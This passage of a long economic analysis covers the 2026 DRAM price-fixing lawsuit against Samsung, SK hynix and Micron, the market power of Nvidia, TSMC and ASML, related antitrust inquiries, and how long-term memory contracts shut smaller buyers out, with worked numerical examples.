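Parallel conduct is lawful by itself, so Wise had to ask whether each step would have made sense for a company acting alone. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, which comes from a case about musical instruments, a move suggests a conspiracy if a sensible company would consider it far too risky without a promise from its rivals. The shift to HBM did not meet that test, because the buyers themselves had alleged that HBM was more profitable when the shift began.

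The three-firm example supports Wise on this point. Suppose each firm makes 22.5 units of conventional DRAM in a full factory, and one firm moves 6.5 units of capacity to HBM. The price of conventional DRAM rises from 32.50 to 39, and the firm's profit from it falls from 506.25 to

16 × (39 − 10) = 464

Moving capacity to HBM is profitable if the HBM earns more than the 42.25 the firm gave up, or 6.50 per unit of capacity. That capacity had been earning 22.50 per unit in conventional DRAM. A firm could therefore gain by switching on its own even if HBM were much less profitable than conventional DRAM, because making less conventional DRAM raises the price of the rest.

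If all three firms make the same move, the price of conventional DRAM rises to 52 and each firm earns 672 from conventional DRAM alone. Each firm benefits if its rivals follow, but it doesn't need them to promise to follow before it makes the move.

### Locked contracts, Crucial and delayed factories

Wise gave more weight to what the companies allegedly did next. All three committed their HBM supply in long-term contracts, while Samsung and SK hynix reportedly refused to sign such contracts with major buyers of conventional DRAM. Micron closed Crucial, its consumer brand. None of the three meaningfully expanded conventional capacity despite record prices. Wise wrote that, at this stage, these appeared to be moves "no reasonable firm would make without a prior agreement".

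A long HBM contract can help a cartel because it stops a maker from moving capacity back to conventional DRAM when that becomes more profitable. If all three makers have signed such contracts, each can be more confident that the others will not suddenly expand their conventional DRAM output. But a maker acting alone would also have good reason to sign, because the contract guarantees a buyer for a product that suits few other customers. It might refuse similar terms for conventional DRAM because it expects the price to rise.

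By late 2026, long-term agreements capped the price of nearly half of what customers bought, according to TrendForce, so the alleged refusals did not become a lasting policy across the market.

Micron's closure of its Crucial business is weaker evidence of conspiracy than Wise's ruling suggests. The buyers stress that Micron closed it "at the most profitable price point in its history", as quoted in MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026). But selling to larger customers was more profitable at the time, and Micron moved chips to them without reducing its output. Micron was also the only one of the three companies to do this.

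The companies' failure to expand is harder to judge, because each could lose revenue in the short run by producing more. Expansion looks more attractive over the life of a factory, so their long-term investment plans are better evidence than their 2026 output.

The buyers allege that Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new factories. Wise compared this with a 1990 Ninth Circuit ruling on petroleum companies, in which the court noted that "Changes in refinery capacity are not readily reversible." A company that holds back without knowing its rivals' plans takes a risk, because it cannot catch up quickly if they build.

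But building a factory is hard to reverse too. A company that finishes one just as prices collapse is stuck with it, so even companies acting independently would probably have postponed factories after the slump of 2022 and 2023. Delays that began in the second half of 2025, when orders were already surging, would be much more suspicious.

### The exit from DDR4 and Chinese competition

According to the complaint, all three companies decided to wind down mainstream DDR4 production between April and June 2025, while DDR4 was still widely used. The companies replied that they had exited DDR4 on different timelines and pointed to growing Chinese production. Wise wrote that, apart from Chinese competition, they "offer no rationale" for such a sudden exit. She added that their fear of that competition "is not in the complaint", so she did not decide whether it was real.

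The companies could make a good case, with evidence, that they acted independently. CXMT's share of DRAM revenue more than doubled in the year after the announcements. A newcomer usually finds older products easier to make, so established companies have reason to abandon those first. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron would have seen the same threat at the same time, and could have reached the same decision within a few months.

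The buyers argue that no outsider can undercut the three companies, partly because US export controls keep Chinese producers from buying current equipment. This argument is less persuasive for DDR4, which can be made without the newest equipment. The buyers put the three companies' combined share of DRAM revenue at more than 91% in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, it was about 87%, according to TrendForce.

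After the announcements, when the price of DDR4 jumped, Samsung and SK hynix reportedly kept some lines running longer than planned. This also supports the companies' defense somewhat, because it does not look like a firmly enforced joint exit from DDR4. Companies pursuing their own profits would keep the lines running, though cartel members cheating on their agreement might too.

### The customer questionnaires

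The buyers' most important new evidence concerns customer screening. They allege that in January 2026 all three companies began asking DRAM customers nearly identical questions. The questions covered where the memory would go, how much the customer wanted and whether the demand was real, according to 松本. A client reported that the forms also asked about the intended use, according to TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring to inflate RAM* (2026). Wise held that these questions "strongly support a plausible inference of conspiracy".

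Questions like these could help cartel members notice if one of them were secretly selling more than it had promised. A maker that learns how much memory a customer needs in total can subtract its own sales and estimate what its rivals are supplying. Checks on resale could also stop traders from selling memory below the price the makers wanted. The buyers interpret the screening as joint control over who gets supply.

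The innocent explanation for the screening is also strong. Suppose a customer needs 100 modules and expects each supplier to deliver only a third of what it orders. The customer may order 100 from each of the three makers, which see total demand for 300. A maker that plans production around such orders will end up with too much capacity. It can protect itself by asking where the memory is going and whether the customer needs it. Tom's Hardware describes the screening as an effort to prevent hoarding and resale.

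Three sales departments facing the same problem could easily think of the same questions. Exporters already ask about destination and use to comply with export controls, so the companies may have adapted similar compliance forms. A large customer would receive all three questionnaires and could have shown one maker's form to another.

The companies offered the AI boom as the obvious explanation. Wise rejected it because the screening began years after the boom and the shift to HBM. Her timing argument is weaker than it first appears, because customers hoard when prices jump and supplies run short, as they did in the months around January 2026. Contract prices for conventional DRAM nearly doubled in the first quarter alone. Makers acting independently would have had little reason to screen orders in 2023, when they had too much stock.

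The companies also objected that the buyers had not alleged any exchange of information about the screening. Wise answered that requiring such direct evidence "is not the standard". She was right at that stage of the case, because the buyers could hardly know about a private exchange before seeing the companies' files.

The questionnaires add little to the buyers' case if they merely cover the same topics. But if they share unusual phrases in the same order, someone probably copied them from a common source, and the companies will have to explain how each of them got that source.

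### How the ruling differs from the one in 2022

Because Wise is a trial judge, she has to follow the Ninth Circuit's 2022 decision. She could let the case continue only if she found that these buyers had alleged something materially different. The table compares her reasoning, as LitNews reports it, with the appeals court's.

| Evidence | Ninth Circuit on the 2016–2018 suit | Judge Wise on the 2026 suit |
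|---|---|---|
| Timing | Announcements spread over two months did not look simultaneous | A delay of four and a half months did not rule out parallel conduct |
| Acting against self-interest | Samsung's rivals could rationally follow its cuts | The HBM shift was rational, but a reasonable firm would not have made several later moves alone |
| Statements to investors | The companies would probably have made them anyway | No different from the statements in the earlier suit |
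| Trade conferences | Rivals had chances to talk, but the buyers did not show that they did | The allegations went further, but she did not rely on them |
| Market concentration | Makes both collusion and lawful parallel conduct easier | Neutral |
| Customer questionnaires | No comparable allegation | Strong support for a conspiracy |

The two judgments on timing conflict less than they seem to. The Ninth Circuit was deciding whether announcements were close enough together to suggest an agreement. Wise was deciding only whether Samsung's cut came too late to count as parallel conduct at all, which is an easier test for the buyers to meet.

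Wise was reluctant to disregard the conference allegations. She wrote that the 2022 decision "seemingly all but forecloses" giving such meetings any weight unless buyers can identify what the companies exchanged there. She also considered the companies' history of price-fixing alongside the new allegations, according to Caixin.

The companies had cited an earlier ruling in which a court said that competitors in a concentrated market watch one another like hawks. Wise replied that the conduct in this complaint was more like "hawks flying in formation", a phrase quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*.

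Her treatment of self-interest is the part most open to challenge. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit accepted that each company could have restrained its supply independently because it expected its rivals to do the same. That reasoning could also explain why none of them expanded in 2025 and 2026. The questionnaires are harder to explain under the earlier decision, because a company can follow its rivals' output without using their questions.

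The companies normally cannot appeal a refusal to dismiss until the case ends. They could appeal earlier only with permission from both Wise and the Ninth Circuit.

### Which documents could settle the question

The buyers can now seek internal records and question employees under oath, a process called discovery. The most useful records would show what each company knew about its rivals when it made a decision, and whether that decision would have been profitable if its rivals had not followed.

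| Issue | Evidence of an agreement | Evidence of separate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | A draft that came from a rival, or companies sharing customers' answers | Drafts by each company's own staff after they noticed suspicious orders |
| DDR4 | Executives who knew rivals' exit dates before customers did | Separate studies of Chinese prices and falling margins |
| Delayed factories | Investment papers that rely on rivals' unpublished plans | Papers that cite weak demand, losses or construction problems |
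| HBM contracts | Promises to rivals to keep capacity in HBM | Forecasts in which the contracts pay off even if rivals expand conventional output |

Investment papers may reveal more than pricing emails. A company acting alone has to guess what its rivals will build, so its forecasts should contain uncertainty and mistakes. If a forecast includes a rival's confidential figures, the company will have to explain where it got them, though an analyst or a shared customer could be an innocent source.

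Testimony from sales staff will matter as much as testimony from chief executives, because mid-level managers and sales representatives handled much of the contact between companies in the cartel of 1998 to 2002. The client who noticed the similar questionnaires could say when each form arrived and whether anyone passed one maker's form to another.

The buyers will need to connect any conversations between rivals to a decision about supply, price or customers. Proof that rivals talked would not be enough, because executives at DRAM companies kept in contact in 2001 even while the companies were fighting a price war. A lack of incriminating messages would make the innocent explanations for the shortage considerably more convincing, but it would not fully clear the companies.

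### Whether competition authorities are investigating

As of early December 2026, no competition authority in the United States, South Korea, China, the European Union or Japan was publicly known to have opened a formal inquiry into the memory prices of 2025 and 2026. The official investigations mentioned in the buyers' complaint are earlier ones, according to Outlook Respawn's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron Sued Over Alleged DRAM Price Fixing* (2026). China's inquiry into the previous price rise began years before the current shortage.

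The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that nobody is investigating. Authorities often begin investigations in secret, and a company that had applied for leniency would have good reason to keep quiet. But without a public investigation, the buyers lack the help that prosecutors gave buyers in the first cartel case. Private plaintiffs can demand documents but cannot protect a witness from prosecution.

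The civil suit could still give a guilty company a reason to confess to prosecutors. Under a 2004 US law, a company that receives leniency and helps the civil plaintiffs pays only for the harm from its own sales, without the usual tripling. If each of the three had overcharged the plaintiffs by $1 billion, together they could owe $9 billion, and the plaintiffs could in principle collect all of it from any one of them. A company that had received leniency and helped the plaintiffs would owe $1 billion. If there was a cartel, a member that finds proof of it while searching its files for this case will have a strong reason to report it before the other two do.

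## Nvidia, TSMC and ASML as dominant suppliers

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron each have to consider what the other two will do, but Nvidia, TSMC and ASML have less reason to worry about rivals. Each can raise its prices, or choose which customers to serve first in a shortage, without coordinating with competitors. Regulators examining these companies therefore look mainly at their contracts, discounts and investments, since there may be no contact with competitors to investigate.

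| | Nvidia | TSMC | ASML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its position | Software and networking | Few defects, advanced packaging | EUV engineering |
| Share | 86% of AI accelerators | About 90% of CoWoS-type packaging | 100% of EUV machines |
| Gross margin | 74.8% (quarter to October 2026) | About 60% (2025) | About 53% (2025) |
| Nearest rivals | Google with Broadcom, AMD, Amazon | Samsung, Intel | None on the market |

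Market share is a poor guide to how much a dominant company can charge. ASML has no competitor in EUV lithography, yet it earns a lower margin than Nvidia or TSMC. Only a handful of chipmakers can use its machines, and ASML needs all of them to keep building factories.

### Nvidia's software and networking

Nvidia released CUDA, its system for programming GPUs, in 2007. Developers have since built a large amount of AI software on it, and they have to rewrite and retest some of that software to use another company's chips. This is largely a one-off cost, while the savings from cheaper chips grow with the number bought.

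Suppose switching from Nvidia to a rival costs a customer $200 million, and the rival's chips are $5,000 cheaper each. The customer breaks even at 40,000 chips. A customer that needs 500,000 chips would save $2.5 billion on chips and should switch, but one that needs 5,000 would save only $25 million and should stay with Nvidia. AI coding tools will probably lower the cost of switching, which would make it worthwhile for smaller customers.

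Nvidia's strongest challengers in late 2026 are mostly companies with enormous computing needs. Google designs its TPUs (tensor processing units) with the chip company Broadcom, and trained its Gemini 3 model entirely on them in 2025. Amazon designs an accelerator called Trainium. AMD is the main rival that sells GPUs to any buyer. According to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, AMD says its hardware is technically better than Nvidia's, and it has agreed multibillion-dollar deals with AI developers and cloud companies.

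Networking also protects Nvidia from competition. Developers train a large model across thousands of accelerators, which constantly exchange results and sit idle if the network is slow. In 2020 Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of fast networking equipment, for about $7 billion. Nvidia can now supply the connections within and between racks as well as the chips, so a rival has to match the performance of a whole system.

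### TSMC's yield and packaging

A factory's yield is the share of its dies that work. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the chance that a die has none is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. An accelerator die covers about 8 square centimetres, and a phone processor about 1.

| Defects per cm² | Yield for a phone processor | Yield for an accelerator die |
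|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |

A manufacturer with the higher defect rate would have to sell wafers for about 10% less to match its rival's cost per working phone chip, and 55% less to match it for accelerators. Designers can narrow this gap by switching off a faulty section of a large die and selling the rest. Still, a small manufacturing advantage becomes a large cost advantage for AI chips, and TSMC learns fastest because it makes the most AI chips.

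Packaging mistakes are even more expensive, because one bad connection can ruin logic dies and HBM stacks that already work. That makes customers reluctant to try a less experienced supplier.

Besides TSMC, only Samsung and Intel are trying to make the most advanced logic chips for outside customers in large volumes. Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract from Tesla in 2025, and Intel offers its own advanced packaging. But Google, AMD and Amazon depend on TSMC for their main accelerators, so when they take business from Nvidia, TSMC usually keeps the manufacturing.

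TSMC sells no chips of its own and gains little by favouring one chip designer over another. This lowers the risk of foreclosure, which Akimitsu defines as using control of a bottleneck to deny rivals access to it. Nvidia has a stronger motive for foreclosure because it sells networking equipment and software as well as accelerators, and faces competitors in those markets.

### ASML's EUV machines

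An EUV machine fires a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin each second, turning the tin into a plasma that emits EUV light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with extremely smooth mirrors from the German company Zeiss. ASML spent about two decades making the machines reliable enough for a factory, while its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on EUV.

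In 2012 three of ASML's customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, bought shares in the company and promised €1.38 billion for its research. They wanted the technology sooner, and no chipmaker could easily have financed it alone.

Chipmakers have no alternative to ASML for EUV machines today. Nikon and Canon still sell lithography machines, but these use longer wavelengths. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. A few American start-ups are developing other light sources.

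### How margins compound in the price of an accelerator

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, cost Nvidia about $6,400 to produce, and that HBM made up nearly half of this. The example below assumes that Nvidia pays $2,900 for HBM and $3,500 to TSMC for everything else, although some of the $3,500 goes to smaller suppliers.

A company's price equals its costs divided by (1 − m), where m is its gross margin. The example uses 66% for the memory maker, which was Micron's margin on memory for large cloud companies in late 2025. TSMC's margin is 60%, and Nvidia's is rounded to 75%.

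| Company | Its costs | Gross margin | Price it charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory maker | $990 | 66% | $2,900 |
| TSMC | $1,400 | 60% | $3,500 |
| Nvidia | $6,400 | 75% | $25,600 |

The memory maker and TSMC together spend about $2,390 on each accelerator, which sells for almost 11 times that. The real price may be higher, since Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang suggested $30,000 to $40,000 in 2024.

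The next table shows the price if one or more of the companies earned a gross margin of 30%.

| Whose margin falls to 30% | Price of the accelerator |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | $25,600 |
| The memory maker's | $19,600 |
| TSMC's | $19,600 |
| Nvidia's | $9,100 |
| All three | $4,900 |

Nvidia's margin matters most because it applies to everything Nvidia buys. These lower prices are only a comparison, since gross margin also has to pay for research, and a company with a 30% gross margin might be unable to develop its next product.

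The compounding also depends on companies keeping the same percentage margin when their costs rise. If the price of HBM doubled and Nvidia kept its 75% margin, the accelerator would cost $11,600 more. If Nvidia passed on only the extra $2,900, the accelerator's price would rise to $28,500 and Nvidia's margin would fall to 67%.

Nvidia's recent forecast looks closer to the second case. The company expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the quarter to January 2027, down from 74.8%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Memory prices were rising, so Nvidia may be absorbing part of the increase or passing it on without its usual markup. The launch of its Vera Rubin systems could also explain some of the fall.

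ASML's prices have much less effect on the final cost. Suppose an EUV machine costs $220 million and prints a million wafer layers a year for five years, or $44 per layer. If a wafer needs 15 such layers and yields enough dies for 25 accelerators, the machine adds about $26 to the cost of each one. TSMC's and Nvidia's markups raise that to roughly $260, or 1% of the accelerator's price. AI developers would barely notice if ASML doubled its prices, but a chipmaker that could not get the machines could not make these chips economically. Akimitsu's argument that losing gallium supply matters more than paying extra for it also applies to ASML's machines.

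### How large buyers can push back

Large customers can offset some of this market power, especially if they can design their own chips. Suppose an accelerator is worth $40,000 to a cloud company and costs Nvidia $6,400. If the cloud company has no alternative and splits the $33,600 gain equally with Nvidia, the price is $23,200.

Now suppose the buyer could use its own chip instead and come out $12,000 ahead. It will accept Nvidia's offer only if it does better than that, so the two sides have just $21,600 to share. The price falls to

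6,400 + 21,600/2 = $17,200

The buyer saves $6,000 on each accelerator, even if it never uses its own chip.

A shortage weakens this threat. If another customer would pay $25,600 for the same accelerator, Nvidia has no reason to accept $17,200. The cloud company will still buy at $25,600, because it gains $14,400 by doing so and only $12,000 by using its own chip. Buyers therefore have the least bargaining power when prices are already high.

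The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data centre products in the quarter to October 2026, and all other customers bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Sales to the other customers nearly tripled in a year, and the growth rates imply that the largest cloud companies' share fell from about 69% to 56%. These companies are still big enough to bargain hard, but Nvidia depends on them less than it did a year earlier.

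Buyers can resist even a monopolist like ASML. In 2024 a TSMC executive complained about the price of ASML's newest EUV machine, around €350 million, and TSMC planned its next manufacturing processes without it. The older EUV machines were good enough, so ASML was in effect competing with its own earlier product.

### Conduct that worries regulators

Regulators and competitors have raised four concerns about how Nvidia uses its position. Public evidence for them varies a great deal.

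| Practice | What is documented | What is alleged or suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating scarce chips | Nvidia decides who gets chips when it cannot fill every order | It gives more to customers who buy its other products |
| Bundling | It sells complete racks that include its own networking | It makes customers take networking equipment or other processors to get enough accelerators |
| Penalising disloyal customers | No authority has published evidence of this | Customers who buy from rivals wait longer for deliveries |
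| Investing in customers | It owns stakes in AI developers and helps smaller cloud companies finance purchases | The money ties customers to Nvidia and shuts out rivals |

US officials are looking into whether Nvidia offered customers larger allocations if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍. Groq is a chip start-up whose technology Nvidia licensed in 2025. Selling one product only to customers who also take another is called tying, and it can be unlawful if the seller has enough market power in the first product.

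Economists have long debated why a monopolist would tie one product to another. Suppose a customer will pay $30,000 for an accelerator with networking, and other companies sell the networking at its cost of $3,000. Nvidia can charge $27,000 for the accelerator alone. If it sells the two together for $30,000, it spends $3,000 making the networking, so it gains nothing by tying them.

The answer changes if Nvidia charges less for accelerators than customers would pay, which a company may do in a shortage to keep their goodwill. If an accelerator sold for $20,000, customers would pay $6,000 for $3,000 worth of networking to move up the queue, so tying would work as a hidden price rise. Tying can also deprive rival networking companies of the sales they need to survive, which would strengthen Nvidia's position after the shortage ends. But a system designed as a whole may work better, and buyers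 may want one company to be responsible when it fails.

The best-known complaint about retaliation came from a competitor, Groq founder Jonathan Ross, who told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that customers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to rivals. His evidence is second-hand, and he was selling a competing product. Nvidia has said it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. But the fear could discourage customers from switching even if Nvidia never delayed an order in retaliation, because a buyer who waits months for chips cannot tell whether the cause is retaliation or an ordinary shortage.

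Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, which use its chips. It also has financing arrangements that help smaller cloud companies buy its chips, and these arrangements could expose it to an antitrust suit, according to LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026).

If Nvidia invests $1 billion in a company that spends the whole sum on its chips, the money comes back as revenue. At a gross margin of 74.8%, the chips cost Nvidia $252 million to make, and Nvidia keeps the shares it bought for $1 billion. When chips are plentiful, this amounts to a large discount that the customer pays for in shares, while Nvidia's list prices stay the same for everyone else. When chips are scarce, Nvidia could have sold them to another customer for cash, so the deal makes sense only if Nvidia values the shares or wants that customer to grow.

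Nvidia has good reason to want smaller cloud companies to grow, because few of them can design their own accelerators. More competition among cloud companies also helps AI developers who rent computing time. Nvidia's investments in these companies would do more harm if they came with a promise not to buy from rivals, but no such promise is publicly known.

### The official inquiries

The US Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump, but the department has not sued. Stan (2026) reported in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the investigation covers the company's acquisitions, its stakes in other firms and whether it pressured buyers. In November, Seyfferth (2026), in *Semafor*, counted three Justice Department proceedings that might affect Nvidia, one of them about antitrust.

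Several deals have drawn separate questions, including Nvidia's September 2026 agreement to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, for about $12.9 billion. Justice Department officials are asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against competitors, Stan reports. For example, Nvidia could make models on the site easier to run on its own chips. Nvidia says Hugging Face will continue to work with other chip and cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so the department can still try to block it.

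Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders, including Ross, without buying the company. In the United States, companies must notify the authorities before a large acquisition, but they may not have to for a licence combined with job offers. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc values the deal at $20 billion, while *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) gives $17 billion.

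According to 鲍, the department has also reviewed Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, which makes software for using AI chips efficiently, and SchedMD, whose software schedules work on supercomputers. The European Commission approved the Run:ai purchase without conditions in 2024. Nvidia had abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022, after the FTC sued to block it.

France's case may produce a decision sooner. Investigators raided Nvidia's French offices in September 2023 during an inquiry into cloud computing, and the French competition authority later opened a separate case on the company. In 2024 the authority warned that the AI industry had become dependent on CUDA. Its head of investigations, Umberto Berkani, said in July 2026, "We are nearing the end of the investigation" (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). He gave no date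 for a ruling, and the case was still open in late October.

French law allows a fine of up to 10% of worldwide annual turnover. Nvidia's revenue was $212 billion in its last two reported quarters alone, so the limit would be above $21 billion, though actual fines are usually far smaller. An order to change how Nvidia sells its chips could matter more to competitors than a fine. The authority also hosted a meeting of G7 competition officials on the key inputs for AI on 4 December 2026 (Autorité de la concurrence, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

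China's case stems from Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which China's market regulator approved in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and not tie accelerators to networking equipment. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antitrust law and those conditions. It did not explain how, and said it would investigate further.

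The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, whose export controls had already stopped Nvidia from selling some products in China. Outsiders cannot judge how strong the case is, as with China's unpublished evidence against the memory makers in 2018.

TSMC and ASML have attracted much less attention from competition authorities. GlobalFoundries, an American contract manufacturer, complained to the European Commission in 2017 that TSMC used loyalty discounts to keep customers from switching, but the Commission did not bring charges.

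### Whether high profits pay for better products

Defenders of these companies usually argue that they became dominant by taking expensive risks that others avoided, and that their profits pay for the next generation of chips. The history supports the first claim, since Nvidia developed CUDA years before AI became a large market and ASML continued with EUV through long delays.

The argument that high prices pay for investment and research is more convincing for TSMC than for Nvidia. TSMC invested about $41 billion in factories and equipment in 2025, a third of its revenue. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported operating expenses, including all its research, of $9.2 billion, or 8% of revenue. It returned about three times as much, $28.1 billion, to shareholders. Nvidia could therefore have charged far less and still paid for its current research.

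That comparison leaves out some of what Nvidia risks. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, secwatch.observer reports. In August its commitments for memory alone were $160 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. These orders give suppliers the confidence to build factories, and Nvidia could lose heavily if demand fell. The orders also reserve supply that Nvidia's competitors might want.

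Nvidia's high profits should attract competitors if they are only a temporary reward for better products. They have attracted mainly very large ones. Google has shown that a developer can train a frontier model without Nvidia's chips, and AMD has won major customers. Small companies have struggled. The British start-up Graphcore, once a promising rival, sold itself to the Japanese investor SoftBank in 2024. Groq brought its chips to market but then licensed its technology to Nvidia. Nvidia also hired Groq's founder, who had earlier accused it of intimidating customers.

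## Reserved supply and who can build frontier models

AI companies increasingly secure memory years before they need it. A developer with money but no reservation may have to wait, pay more, or rent computing power from a company that ordered earlier. OpenAI made the best-known attempt to reserve memory, but what it announced fell well short of a purchase.

### OpenAI's letters of intent

On 1 October 2025, Samsung and SK hynix signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025). Such letters usually don't oblige anyone to buy or sell. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) said the two makers planned to scale up production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month", but gave no price, delivery date or minimum purchase.

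Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40 percent of global DRAM* compared this target with an estimated industry-wide capacity of 2.07 million DRAM wafers a month. On those figures, OpenAI's share would be 43%, which the article rounded to about 40%.

That compares a future target with past capacity. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), an investment firm's analysis, reports that Kim Yong-beom, a South Korean presidential adviser, said OpenAI wanted the 900,000 wafers a month in 2029. If world capacity grew by a third by then, OpenAI's share would be about 33%. Burch put Samsung's capacity at roughly 680,000 wafers a month in February 2026 and SK hynix's at 620,000. To supply 900,000 from those factories, the two companies would have to give OpenAI 69% of their output and turn away most of their other customers.

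Burch nevertheless treats the letters as firm orders and argues that OpenAI was buying far more than it needed. The target comes to 10.8 million wafers a year, while Burch estimates that a 10-gigawatt group of data centres needs about 3 million in total. Burch's stated assumptions, 3 million circuit boards at half a wafer each, give 1.5 million. Burch suggests that one motive was to keep memory out of phones and PCs so that people could not run AI models on their own devices.

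The letters don't support this theory, because they did not commit OpenAI to buying anything. OpenAI has also been short of computing power. In September 2026 it stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan because demand for its Astra model exceeded capacity, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*.

No binding order for the 900,000 wafers is publicly known. In November 2026, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) still described the figure as a production target. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just visited both makers in South Korea, and neither announced a new memory deal. Separately, *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry that is running out* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it is jointly researching and producing next-generation chips with Samsung.

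OpenAI may also get memory through Broadcom, which is helping it develop its own accelerators. According to Telecompaper's *Samsung and Broadcom expand chip collaboration for AI infrastructure*, Samsung and Broadcom signed a memorandum in July 2026 covering HBM and chip manufacturing, and they expect the collaboration to be worth more than $200 billion over five years.

The memorandum was part of $950 billion in planned deals between South Korean memory makers and American technology companies. SK hynix accounted for the other $750 billion, also over five years, with customers including Nvidia, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *S Korean chipmakers to supply US tech firms in $950 bln deals*. That would average $150 billion a year, about two-thirds of SK hynix's annualized DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

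Some of these plans are not firm either. Kim said the companies had agreed to "pursue cooperation". *SK Hynix and Nvidia strike long-term deal to co-develop next-generation HBM* (Chen, 2026) reports that SK Group and Nvidia signed letters of intent for their part of the plans, which also includes building data centres.

OpenAI's announcement may still have raised memory prices. A buyer who expects one customer to take 40% of the world's supply has good reason to order early. But cloud companies were settling their 2026 budgets in the same weeks, so the timing alone cannot show how much of the price rise OpenAI caused.

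### How long-term agreements work

Memory makers traditionally negotiated prices every month or quarter, and customers often cancelled orders when the market turned. Under a long-term agreement (LTA), a customer commits to buying for several years. 理財周刊's *AI業者與記憶體廠商簽訂長約 雙方背後考量與後續影響為何* (2026), an article in a Taiwanese investment magazine, lists terms that can divide the risk between the two sides, including a minimum volume, an option to buy more, a price floor and ceiling, and prepayment. A customer may also have to pay for some of the memory it doesn't collect, and may be able to switch from one generation of HBM to the next.

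Suppose a cloud company agrees to buy 100,000 server memory modules a quarter for five years. It pays the market price, but never less than $500 or more than $1,000 per module.

| Market price | Price the company pays | Effect of the contract, per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $1,000 | Saves $50 million |
| $800 | $800 | None |
| $300 | $500 | Costs an extra $20 million |

The memory maker gives up some profit in a boom in exchange for protection in a slump. The customer gets a guaranteed supply, which can be worth more than the saving on price, because accelerators and data centres earn nothing until the memory arrives.

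These agreements now cover a large part of the market. *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung had signed five-year deals with five major data centre customers by July 2026 and was finishing talks with five more. *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said such deals took up about 70% of capacity at the two South Korean makers and 60% at Micron. Weighted by each maker's share of DRAM revenue, these figures amount to about 59% of the world's DRAM.

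This is compatible with TrendForce's estimate that price ceilings cover nearly half of purchases, because some agreements may have no ceiling or may not have started.

Micron's total is harder to interpret. *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027* (Li, 2026) put Micron's customer deals at $100 billion, less than two quarters of the company's revenue at its recent rate. The deals could still cover most of its capacity if the total counts only minimum payments, or if Micron has signed many more since June.

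### How reservations shut other buyers out

A buyer has to convince the memory maker that it will still be able to pay in five years. In the example, the cloud company commits to buying 2 million modules, which will cost at least $1 billion given the floor price. If the maker wants 20% of that in advance, the company must pay $200 million before it receives any modules. A large company that can borrow at 5% pays $10 million a year in interest on that sum. For a start-up whose investors expect a 15% return, the same sum costs $30 million a year, and the maker may not accept its commitment at all.

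A developer that raises money now may also have to wait years for memory. Makers had settled much of their 2027 supply by early August 2026, according to *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026). Samsung said in late October that its HBM for 2027 was sold out. SK hynix described its output through 2029 as effectively accounted for, though Jie notes that this included volumes still under negotiation.

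Reservations also push more of a shortage onto buyers who don't have them. Suppose buyers want 110 units of memory at the current price, but makers can supply only 100. With the short-run price elasticity of −0.2 assumed earlier, the price has to rise by 61% before buyers cut back to 100.

Now suppose cloud companies account for half of that demand and have reserved all 55 units they want at a capped price. The remaining buyers also want 55 units, but only 45 are left. The price they pay rises to

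(55/45)⁵ ≈ 2.73 times its earlier level

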